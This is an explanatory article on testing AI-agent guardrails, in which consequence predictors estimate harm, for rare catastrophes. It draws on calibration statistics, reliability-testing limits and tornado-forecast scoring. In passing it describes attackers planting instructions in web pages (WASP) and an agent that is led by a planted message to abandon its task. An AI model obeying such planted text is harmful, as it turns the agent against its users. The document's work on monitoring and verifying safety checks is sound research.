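# Verifying a consequence predictor's reliability on rare catastrophic outcomes

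## What a consequence predictor does and why its rarest predictions matter most

A consequence predictor is a model that takes a situation and a proposed action and returns probabilities for possible outcomes, including harmful ones. Developers build such models to check AI agents, which are programs, usually based on large language models, that send emails, edit files, run commands and spend money with little supervision. Some of an agent's mistakes are hard to reverse, so it helps to estimate the damage before the action runs.

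A predictor's probability estimates matter most for catastrophes, where there are the fewest outcomes to check them against. If a predictor gives a 30% chance that a command will crash a server, running a few hundred such commands will show whether 30% was about right. But if it gives a one-in-ten-million chance that a transfer order will bring down a payment system, nobody is likely to see enough such orders to check the estimate. Weather forecasters have struggled with the same problem since they began predicting tornadoes in the 1880s, and much of the method for testing rare predictions comes from them.

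### From a proposed action to a decision

The predictor estimates harm, and a separate rule, the guardrail, blocks an action when that estimate passes a threshold. Suppose an agent tidying a company's file storage proposes to delete a folder. The surrounding software intercepts the command before it runs. The predictor receives the command and a description of the situation (the folder's contents, the user's request, and the agent's recent steps) and returns, say, a probability of 0.004 that the deletion will destroy the only copy of something. If the guardrail's threshold is 0.001, it blocks the command, and the agent must propose something else or refer the matter to a person. The command would run if the threshold were 0.01.

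The predictor must estimate how likely an outcome would be if the agent acted, which can differ from how often that outcome has followed similar actions. If the company's engineers have deleted thousands of folders without loss because they always made a backup first, a model that has learned only the association between deletions and good outcomes will give a low probability of loss even for an agent that made no backup. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the same point about driving. A model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse.

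Decision theory usually sets the threshold by comparing the cost of blocking an action, C, with the loss if the harm happens, L. The guardrail should block the action when its probability of harm exceeds C/L. If blocking costs $100 in delay and the harm would cost $100,000, the threshold is one in 1,000. For a harm of $1 billion, it is one in ten million. Worse harms therefore have lower thresholds. If an action's true chance of causing the billion-dollar loss is one in 200,000, its expected loss is $5,000, and the guardrail should block it at a cost of $100. But a predictor that understates the chance a hundredfold returns one in 20 million, which is below the threshold, so the guardrail allows the action.

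### Three designs

Researchers use various names for these systems, most often "world model", and the systems' outputs differ considerably. The term "consequence predictor" covers all three designs below because each has a component that estimates the results of a possible action in a given situation.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a predictor whose training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how it would serve as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H in ordinary language. For each output that the system might release, the predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that the system releases the output and once supposing that it abstains. The guardrail then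 compares the two on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that. The system withholds the output when

logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose.

For rare harms, p/(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the rule effectively depends on the ratio of two small probabilities. An output that raises the chance of H from one in a million to one in 100,000 increases the log-odds by 2.3, while one that raises it from 10% to 20% increases them by only 0.81. If α were 1, for example, the guardrail would withhold the first output, which adds nine chances in a million, and release the second, which adds ten in a hundred. A small enough α would withhold both. Because the rule depends on the ratio, understating both probabilities a hundredfold barely changes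 the difference in log-odds, and the decision stays the same. But if the predictor understates only the probability on release by that factor, the difference shrinks by 4.6, and an output that multiplies the danger by a hundred appears to add none.

A probability of zero has infinite log-odds, so Bengio and colleagues replace every probability below some small floor with the floor itself. They don't specify the floor's value. If it were one in a million, a thousandfold rise from one in ten billion to one in ten million would not affect the calculation, because both probabilities would be replaced with one in a million.

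The rule relies on the assumption that abstaining is safe. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but much less so for one that should have warned a nurse about an overdose, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis. The threshold α also applies to only one output at a time. They set another limit for the deployment as a whole, and they grant that many releases, each acceptable alone, could together exceed it. With a mental-health chatbot, which is their example, serious harm to many users would probably take a long run of replies, each of which leaves someone slightly more vulnerable. In the simplest case, a million releases that each add a one-in-a-million chance of some harm add about one expected harm in total. The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but developers still need to check how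 the small risks combine.

"Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For a water-treatment plant's controller, the world model could be a set of equations that give the chlorine level downstream for each valve setting, and the specification could require the level to stay under a limit all year with a probability of at least 0.999999. The world model is the consequence predictor, while the specification and the verifier serve as the guardrail, possibly checking the whole controller before anyone switches it on. Because the proof is relative to the world model, it would remain valid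 even if the plant were unsafe because the equations left out the possibility of a corroded valve.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) implements the third design as a guardrail for computer-using agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. Its motivating case is an agent that changes the system's own version of Python, a programming language, to get one project running, and so breaks other services that depend on the old version. To catch such problems, SafePred uses a language model as its world model. The model receives the state of the screen, the candidate action, the user's goal, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of safety policies. It predicts in words what the action will change immediately and how it will affect the task later, and it lists the policies the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score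 is at or below a threshold τ, the action can run. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation of the predicted trouble and tries again with a revised plan.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks with opportunities for unsafe behaviour, the agent complied with the policies in 87% of tasks without a guardrail and 99% with SafePred. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. These gains are large, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks mostly contain immediate violations and few delayed or cumulative harms.

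### When the output is a probability

The risk score in SafePred is a grade of severity, though it looks like a probability. In one published example, an agent that was meant to indent some lines of code met a planted message telling it to stop, and proposed to abandon the task. The model listed two violated policies and gave a risk score of 0.8. The method does not establish that eight in ten such actions end in harm. Evaluators can check whether worse actions get higher scores, but they can't judge whether 0.8 is too high until someone works out what frequency of harm it corresponds to.

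*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a system that models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. One can use the chain to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If 2% of visits to state A lead to B, and 5% of visits to B lead to an accident, the route through B gives an agent in A a 0.1% chance of an accident. The result is a true probability for an outcome rarer than either of the steps that lead to it. However, a chain estimated purely from counts gives probability zero to any step that no recorded agent has taken.

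In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to produce two scores between 0 and 1 before each action, one for immediate hazard and one for risk that builds up over several steps. The guardrail then passes, holds or blocks the action. The training targets for the second score shrink with distance from the hazard, so a step well before an accident may have a target of about 0.1 even though the accident did follow in that recorded run. The score can therefore be a useful early warning, but it isn't the probability of an accident. Lin and colleagues also call their thresholds calibrated because they chose them from the scores of safe runs to limit false alarms, which is different from calibrating the scores as probabilities.

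If agents behave more safely with a guardrail switched on, that may not show that its predictor is reliable. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-27B. The agent scored 85.1 out of 100 for keeping within its permitted boundaries when genuine predictions controlled which actions could run, and 76.8 with no predictions. When the researchers inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1, while the score for completing tasks fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Presumably an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. Since a guardrail can improve safety scores even when its predictions are reversed, the predictions need to be tested separately.

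### Calibration, discrimination, base rate and tail

The base rate is how often an event happens across all cases. If agents take 10,000 actions and 100 of them end in harm, the base rate of harm is 1%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A predictor that gives 1% to each of the 10,000 actions is perfectly calibrated, since 1% of them end in harm, but a guardrail using it could only block every action or none. The predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that end in the event than to cases that do not. A better predictor might give 9.1% to 1,000 of the actions, of which 91 end in harm, and 0.1% to the other 9,000, of which 9 do. It is also calibrated, and a guardrail that blocks actions rated above 5% could prevent 91 of the 100 harms.

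Dividing all of that predictor's probabilities by ten gives the risky actions 0.91% and the rest 0.01%. Discrimination doesn't change, because the cases stay in the same order. But the probabilities now add up to 10 expected harms when there are 100, and the guardrail with the 5% threshold blocks nothing. A guardrail with a fixed threshold therefore needs both discrimination and calibration.

A low base rate makes it easy to overrate a predictor. A program that labels every action safe is right 99% of the time in this example, and 99.9999% of the time at a base rate of one in a million. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they tested seven prediction models. Where most recorded steps were safe, a model could keep a fairly high accuracy while missing a substantial share of the risky ones. In a test on recorded steps from WASP, SafePred labelled 90.6% of steps correctly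 and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones, but the share of unsafe steps it caught depends on how common they were. Those figures imply that it caught slightly under half of them if one step in ten was unsafe, and nearly four in five if three in ten were.

Harms also differ in size, and the rarest and most severe outcomes lie in the tail of the probability distribution. A predictor can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong in the tail. For example, 100,000 actions might each have a 1% chance of an ordinary harm that costs $10,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 billion. A predictor might be exactly right about the ordinary harms but put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million, which is a hundred times too low. Its predictions would then imply an expected total of 1,000.01 harms, when the true expected total is 1,001. Chance alone moves the total up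 or down by about 30, so no check on the total will reveal the error.

The predictor is right about 99.9% of the harmful events but underestimates the expected loss by a factor of about 50. Its forecasts imply an expected loss of $20 million, half of it from catastrophes, while the true expected loss is $1.01 billion.

### A year of a guardrail's forecasts

Suppose a company lets AI agents pay suppliers, reorder stock and change server settings, and every proposed action must first go through a consequence predictor and a guardrail. For each action, the predictor gives the probability of a loss above $10,000, above $1 million and above $100 million. In one year, the guardrail releases one million actions. The company can add up the probabilities for these actions at each level to get the expected number of losses according to the forecasts. At the end of the year, its accountants count the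 actual losses.

| Size of loss | Average forecast per action | Losses the forecasts imply | Losses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 2,040 |
| Above $1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 38 |
| Above $100 million | 1 in 5 million | 0.2 | 0 |

The rows overlap, so a loss of $3 million counts in the top two. The table omits actions that the guardrail blocked, because nobody found out what they would have done.

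## Stating a testable claim and counting the trials it needs

In the last row of the table, the forecasts imply 0.2 losses above $100 million, and the accountants found none. That result is consistent with the forecasts, but even if they were ten times too low, there would still be about a one in seven chance of a year without such a loss. To judge how strongly this result supports the forecasts, an evaluator needs to know exactly what the company claimed and how many independent trials it ran.

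### Writing a claim that can fail

No outcome could contradict the claim that a predictor is "reliable for catastrophes". A company could instead commit itself to something like this before the year begins:

> Before each action that the guardrail releases next year, version 3.2 of the predictor will record the probability that the action causes a loss above $100 million within 90 days, compared with not taking it. An outside accountant who has not seen the forecasts will decide which losses count. If the forecasts add up to 0.2 and two or more such losses occur, the company will withdraw its claim that the forecasts are calibrated.

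If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance of at least one loss in the year is 18%, and the chance of two or more is only 1.8%. Two losses would therefore be good evidence against calibration. But the test would often miss a bad predictor, because even if the forecasts were ten times too low, two or more losses would occur in only 59% of years.

Without the 90-day horizon, the count would never be final, because an action from last spring could still cause a loss next year. The horizon also means the accountant has to wait until the end of March to finish scoring December's actions.

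The claim also needs a unit of exposure, which defines what counts as one trial. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that an aircraft's control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. An AI agent might make the same payment with one command or with fifty, so an evaluator who counted commands could report fifty times as many safe trials with no more money at risk.

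Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, work through a similar case, a monitor that allows or stops a driverless car's manoeuvres. They count each decision by the monitor as one trial, however many camera frames went into it, and include only decisions that a single software version made in similar driving conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also limits a reliability claim based on tests to the software version tested.

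The comparison action matters because some losses would have happened anyway. If an agent orders stock from a supplier that then collapses, a human buyer might have placed the same order. The agent's order could therefore be harmful compared with ordering nothing but harmless compared with leaving the decision to the buyer. The accountant can count the losses that followed an action, but working out how many it caused requires further evidence about what would have happened under the alternative.

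Whoever judges the outcomes should follow a rule fixed in advance and should not see the predictor's scores, because a low score may persuade them that a loss had some other cause. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the judges can often apply the rule by watching what happened next. But if the monitor made the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. The judges then have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done, and their answer depends partly on that simulation.

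The judges should also record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad give a made-up log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only that there were four errors, an assessor could not tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can make a dangerously optimistic claim.

The company should archive every forecast, along with the time it was made and the predictor's version, in a place where the developers can't change it. A model trained after a disaster is likely to assign that disaster a high probability, but this isn't evidence that a model trained before it would have done the same.

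### The rule of three

Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same probability p of ending in the event. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without an event, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. Showing that an event is rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials in which it doesn't occur.

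The bound means that if p were above 3/n, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about which values of p were likely before the trials.

When some events do occur, the evaluator can use the Poisson distribution. If there are many independent trials, each with a small probability of an event, the chance of exactly k events is close to e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!, where μ is the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities don't need to be equal, so this works even though a predictor gives a different one to each action. The exact 95% interval for μ runs from the value that gives k or more events a 2.5% chance to the value that gives k or fewer events a 2.5% chance. For an upper bound alone, the evaluator can use the value that gives k or fewer events a 5% chance, as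 the rule of three does.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number | 95% upper bound alone | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.00 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.74 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 6.30 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 7.75 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 16.96 | 17.0 million |

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, and estimated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as that driver would have had none 30% of the time. By the rule of three, the Atlanta figures alone are compatible with a rate of such crashes up to 2.5 times the human rate.

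### What the $100 million row can show

The occurrence ratio is the number of events observed divided by the number the forecasts implied. For losses above $100 million it is 0/0.2, or zero. But the upper bound on the expected number of losses is 3.0, so the long-run ratio could be as high as 3.0/0.2, or 15. The forecasts averaged one loss in 5 million actions, and the true rate could be as high as one in 333,000. For a loss of exactly $100 million, the expected cost per action would then be $300 rather than $20.

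The evaluator can also compare the chance of a year without such a loss under particular hypotheses. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If they are two times too low, it is 67%, so observing no losses favours "calibrated" by only about 1.2 to 1. If they are ten times too low, the expected number of losses is 2 and the chance of none is e^(−2), or 13.5%, which favours "calibrated" by about 6 to 1. If they are a hundred times too low, the expected number is 20 and the chance of none is about two in a billion, so a year without a loss excludes an error that large.

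A year with no catastrophes is not evidence that the forecasts are calibrated rather than too high. The chance of such a year is 82% if the forecasts are calibrated and 98% if they are ten times too high.

More data would lower the upper bound on the ratio only slowly. To bring it down from 15 to 2, the company would need 7.5 million actions without a loss, which would take seven and a half years at its present rate. Even if the predictor were perfectly calibrated, the company would probably have a loss before then, since the predictor's forecasts imply a 78% chance of at least one in that time.

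### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian evaluator multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. An evaluator who starts the year with even odds between "calibrated" and "ten times too low" will end it at 6 to 1, or 86% confident in "calibrated". Between "calibrated" and "two times too low", the same evaluator moves from 50% to 55%. To end at 95%, the evaluator would need to start at 76% in the first comparison and at 94% in the second, where nearly all the final confidence comes from the prior.

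Littlewood and Strigini showed how general this problem is. They considered a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who began with no particular view of its failure rate. Under the prior they chose to represent this ignorance, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give the program only an even chance of running another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini then asked what the observer would need to believe before the test to conclude from those 1,000 hours that the program had an even chance of running for a million without failing. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave it a 46% chance of doing so before the test.

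A prior therefore needs supporting evidence, perhaps from smaller harms, simulated trials or an analysis of how the predictor works. Such evidence rarely justifies a full probability distribution over failure rates. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The method then finds, among all the priors consistent with that statement, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

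To support a claim that the rate is below p when no failures have occurred, the worst prior puts probability θ on the goal itself and the rest just above p. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

trials without a failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer would need 69 million miles without a death. With 10% confidence it would take 476 million. The standard calculation without a prior gives 275 million.

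The same formula works for the $100 million forecasts. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that they are not too low at all needs 3.7 million actions without a loss to show that they are too low by at most a factor of two. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs about 26 million, but five losses would be expected over that many actions even if the forecasts were calibrated.

A failure can greatly increase the amount of testing this kind of argument needs. In one of Zhao, Salako and colleagues' examples, with a stricter safety claim and a single death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely.

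### When cases come in clusters

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, and an agent's actions often are not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A program may receive a run of similar inputs that it handles badly, an early failure may corrupt its internal state, or its operating conditions may steadily worsen. Likewise, a company's purchasing agents might all rely on the same wrong exchange rate for an afternoon.

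Suppose the company's million actions came in 10,000 batches of 100, and that if one action in a batch causes a catastrophe, each of the others has a probability ρ of doing so as well. For rare events, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of actions in a batch. If ρ is 0.1, the million actions are worth about 92,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the catastrophe rate rises from 3 in a million to 33 in a million, and the forecasts could be about 160 times too low instead of 15. If every action in a batch succeeds or fails together, the company has only 10,000 trials. A large AI provider could easily log three million actions in a day, but if they all depended on one model and one payment network, that day would be much weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

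Estimating ρ is difficult when no catastrophe has occurred. Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to include doubts about independence. They find that in some circumstances, an assessor should have less confidence in a system that never failed during testing than in one that failed a few times. A very safe system would produce a long run without failures, but so would a system that fails in rare, long bursts and hasn't yet had one. A few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts. They also find that testing doesn't help an assessor who starts with too little confidence, because as failure-free trials accumulate, they eventually reduce that confidence.

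### Checking the forecasts as the evidence arrives

A company would want to learn that its predictor is dangerous before the end of a year-long evaluation. But if an evaluator applies an ordinary 5% test every month and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm over the year will be higher than 5%, because each additional test is another opportunity for one.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoid this by updating a likelihood ratio after every trial. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the forecasts are ten times too low. For an action with forecast q, the ratio of "ten times too low" to "calibrated" is multiplied by 10 if a loss follows and by about 1 − 9q if none does. After k losses, with forecasts that add up to Λ, it stands at

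10ᵏ e^(−9Λ).

If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected value of this number is always 1. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity an e-value if its expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. If the hypothesis is true, a running e-value of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check every day and reject the hypothesis of calibration as soon as the number reaches 20. Two losses by the middle of the year would take it to 41. If the second loss came on the last day, the number would reach only 16.5, and the evaluator would have to keep watching.

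The inverted ratio tests the hypothesis that the forecasts are at least ten times too low. If no losses occur, it reaches 20 after 1.67 million actions, or 20 months. An evaluator who planned to check only once could reject the hypothesis after 18 months, so being able to check at any time adds two months. Rejecting the hypothesis that the forecasts are at least two times too low would take 15 years without a loss. Calibrated forecasts would imply three losses in that time, so a more realistic estimate that allows for losses is about 49 years.

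These tests allow some dependence between trials. They require each forecast to be right given everything that happened before it, and the evaluator must enter the results in chronological order. If a hundred actions run before anyone knows the outcome of the first, the evaluator should treat them as one step with one forecast for the whole batch.

### The limits of testing

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined these limits for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. At that rate, a program would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait over 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

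They also examined models that extrapolate how a program's failure rate falls as developers fix bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in the same year. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good development practice, backup systems and mathematical proofs. Combining these with testing allowed somewhat stronger claims, but still far weaker ones than aircraft makers needed. Because of this difficulty, the aviation software standard of the time set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance required.

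The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation for driving. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. More common harms need far fewer miles to test. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

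Even those figures are based on a known, fixed human rate, but the rate has changed since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that allowing for uncertainty in the benchmark would require still more driving.

Much larger fleets have made it possible to collect data over far more miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Strigini (2025) answered the objection that 100 cars was an arbitrary number. The software researcher Derek Jones had calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that RAND had asked how to justify putting a vehicle on the roads in large numbers, and Jones's fleet would already be there. A consequence predictor faces the same serious difficulty, because a company can collect millions of real outcomes only by letting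 agents act on forecasts it hasn't yet verified.

Waymo's record shows how much a large fleet can establish after deployment. Through March 2026, over about 220 million miles, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. Those figures imply about 50 expected crashes and 3 observed. If the expected count is accurate, the exact Poisson interval puts the true rate at between 1% and 18% of the human rate, which is strong evidence of a large improvement. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts see limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

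Deaths are still hard to assess. By September the fleet had driven 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is almost the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock require, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

Faster computers have helped as well. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If such a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 1.3 years. By the time Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and they thought the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and its judgments of right and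 wrong could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that others had attributed to their earlier paper. How much one can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it. A consequence predictor can score a million archived situations quickly, but unless simulation supplies the outcomes, evaluators still have to wait for them.

Software updates cause a further problem because evidence about the old version may not fully apply to the new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked out how much evidence carries over when an assessor believes, but isn't certain, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In their example, the old version had driven the 69 million death-free miles it needed. The new version would need no further miles if the assessor were certain, 19 million at 99% confidence, and about 170 million at 80% confidence,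 which is more than the old version had needed. A company that retrained its consequence predictor every quarter would have only 250,000 actions for each version. If it could not justify carrying evidence over, then after a quarter without a loss above $100 million, the new version's forecasts could still be 60 times too low.

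## Scoring yes-or-no warnings of rare events

A guardrail turns each probability into a decision to block or allow. If an evaluator records these decisions without enforcing them, each flag is a warning that turns out to be right or wrong. Meteorologists were publishing counts of yes-or-no warnings by 1884, and one set of counts from that year is still the standard example of how a score can mislead.

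### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May 1884. Each forecast stated whether conditions in a district favoured tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. Finley counted a warning as correct if at least one funnel cloud appeared in the district during that time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results in a contingency table, which sorts every case by what the forecaster predicted and what happened:

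| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No warning | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Of Finley's 100 warnings, 28 were right and 72 were wrong, so by this measure he would have done better to issue none.

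Finley's warnings were still much better than chance. If he had issued 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. His 28 hits were 15 times as many, as Ebert and Milne (2022) note in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and because the 2,680 correct negatives far outnumber all other outcomes.

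Some of the false alarms may also have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but thought they were too few to cover the districts. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, considers unreported tornadoes the most likely reason that Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported. Similarly, if a company's accountants overlook a loss, a correct warning of that loss is recorded in the table as a false alarm.

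### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

The hit rate, H, is the share of events that the forecaster warned of. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-events that drew a warning. For Finley,

H = 28 / (28 + 23) = 0.549

F = 72 / (72 + 2,680) = 0.026

F, the false-alarm rate, is easily confused with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that were false. Finley's false-alarm ratio was 72%, while his false-alarm rate was only 2.6%. They differ so much because there were 54 cases without a tornado for every case with one. For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, a guardrail with an F of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each harm, even if it caught every harm. A developer who reports "1% false alarms" therefore needs to say whether that is 1% of harmless cases or 1% of warnings.

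H depends only on the cases that ended in the event, and F only on the cases that did not. A score calculated from H and F alone is independent of the base rate, so it doesn't change merely because a test contains more harmless cases. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) adds the condition that the events and the non-events in the sample must each be representative. If a developer pads a benchmark with thousands of trivially safe actions, such as opening a file to read it, F will fall even though the predictor is no better.

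Finley's critics proposed several replacements for accuracy within six months. Writing a for hits, b for false alarms, c for misses, d for correct negatives, n for the total and r for the hits expected by chance, some of the best-known scores give these results on his table:

| Score | Formula | Finley's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d)/n | 0.966 |
| Threat score (Gilbert, 1884) | a/(a + b + c) | 0.228 |
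| Equitable threat score (Gilbert, 1884) | (a − r)/(a + b + c − r) | 0.216 |
| Peirce score (C. S. Peirce, 1884) | H − F | 0.523 |
| Odds ratio | ad/(bc) | 45.3 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a warning when a tornado follows by the odds of a warning when none does. It equals 1 for random warnings and has no upper limit.

### Why these scores fail as events become rarer

As events become rarer, all of these scores approach values that reveal little about the forecaster. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, explain this with a simple model. Forecasters usually catch a smaller share of more extreme events, and in the model this share, the hit rate, falls as a power of the base rate p.

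Take an invented forecaster whose hit rate is p^0.25 and who issues exactly as many warnings as there are events:

| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Threat score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 98.6% | 0.19 | 67 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 99.98% | 0.05 | 1,230 |
| 1 in a million | 3.2% | 99.9998% | 0.02 | 34,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the forecaster appears to become nearly perfect, nearly useless or hundreds of times more skilful, depending on the score. Hits make up a share p^1.25 of all cases, while misses and false alarms are each close to p. As p shrinks, hits become rare faster than errors do, so the threat score falls towards zero. The odds ratio is roughly the share of hits divided by the product of the two error shares, or p^1.25/p², which grows without limit. The Peirce score approaches the hit rate, which also falls towards zero.

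Stephenson and colleagues found the same pattern in 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They compared the Met Office's forecasts with "persistence" forecasts, which repeat the previous six hours' rain, and with random forecasts. At high rainfall thresholds, the accuracy of all three approached 100%.

### From EDS to EDI and SEDI

Their remedy was to measure how quickly the hit rate falls. The extreme dependency score, EDS, is

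EDS = 2 ln p / ln(Hp) − 1

where Hp is the share of all cases that are hits. If the hit rate falls as p^δ, EDS settles at (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) for very rare events. Random forecasts that issue as many warnings as there are events have a hit rate equal to p, so δ is 1 and EDS is 0. If the hit rate doesn't fall at all, EDS is 1 in the limit.

At Eskdalemuir, EDS settled near 0.65 for the Met Office forecast and 0.35 for the persistence forecast. Those values imply that each time the rain became ten times rarer, the Met Office's hit rate fell by about 40% and the persistence forecast's by about two-thirds. EDS could therefore distinguish two forecasts that looked equally good when scored by accuracy.

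EDS has no term for false alarms, so forecasters can easily inflate it by issuing too many warnings. Finley's table gives an EDS of 0.74, but he could have raised it to a perfect 1 by forecasting a tornado every time. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledged the omission and advised forecasters to also publish the frequency bias, which is the number of warnings divided by the number of events and was 1.96 for Finley.

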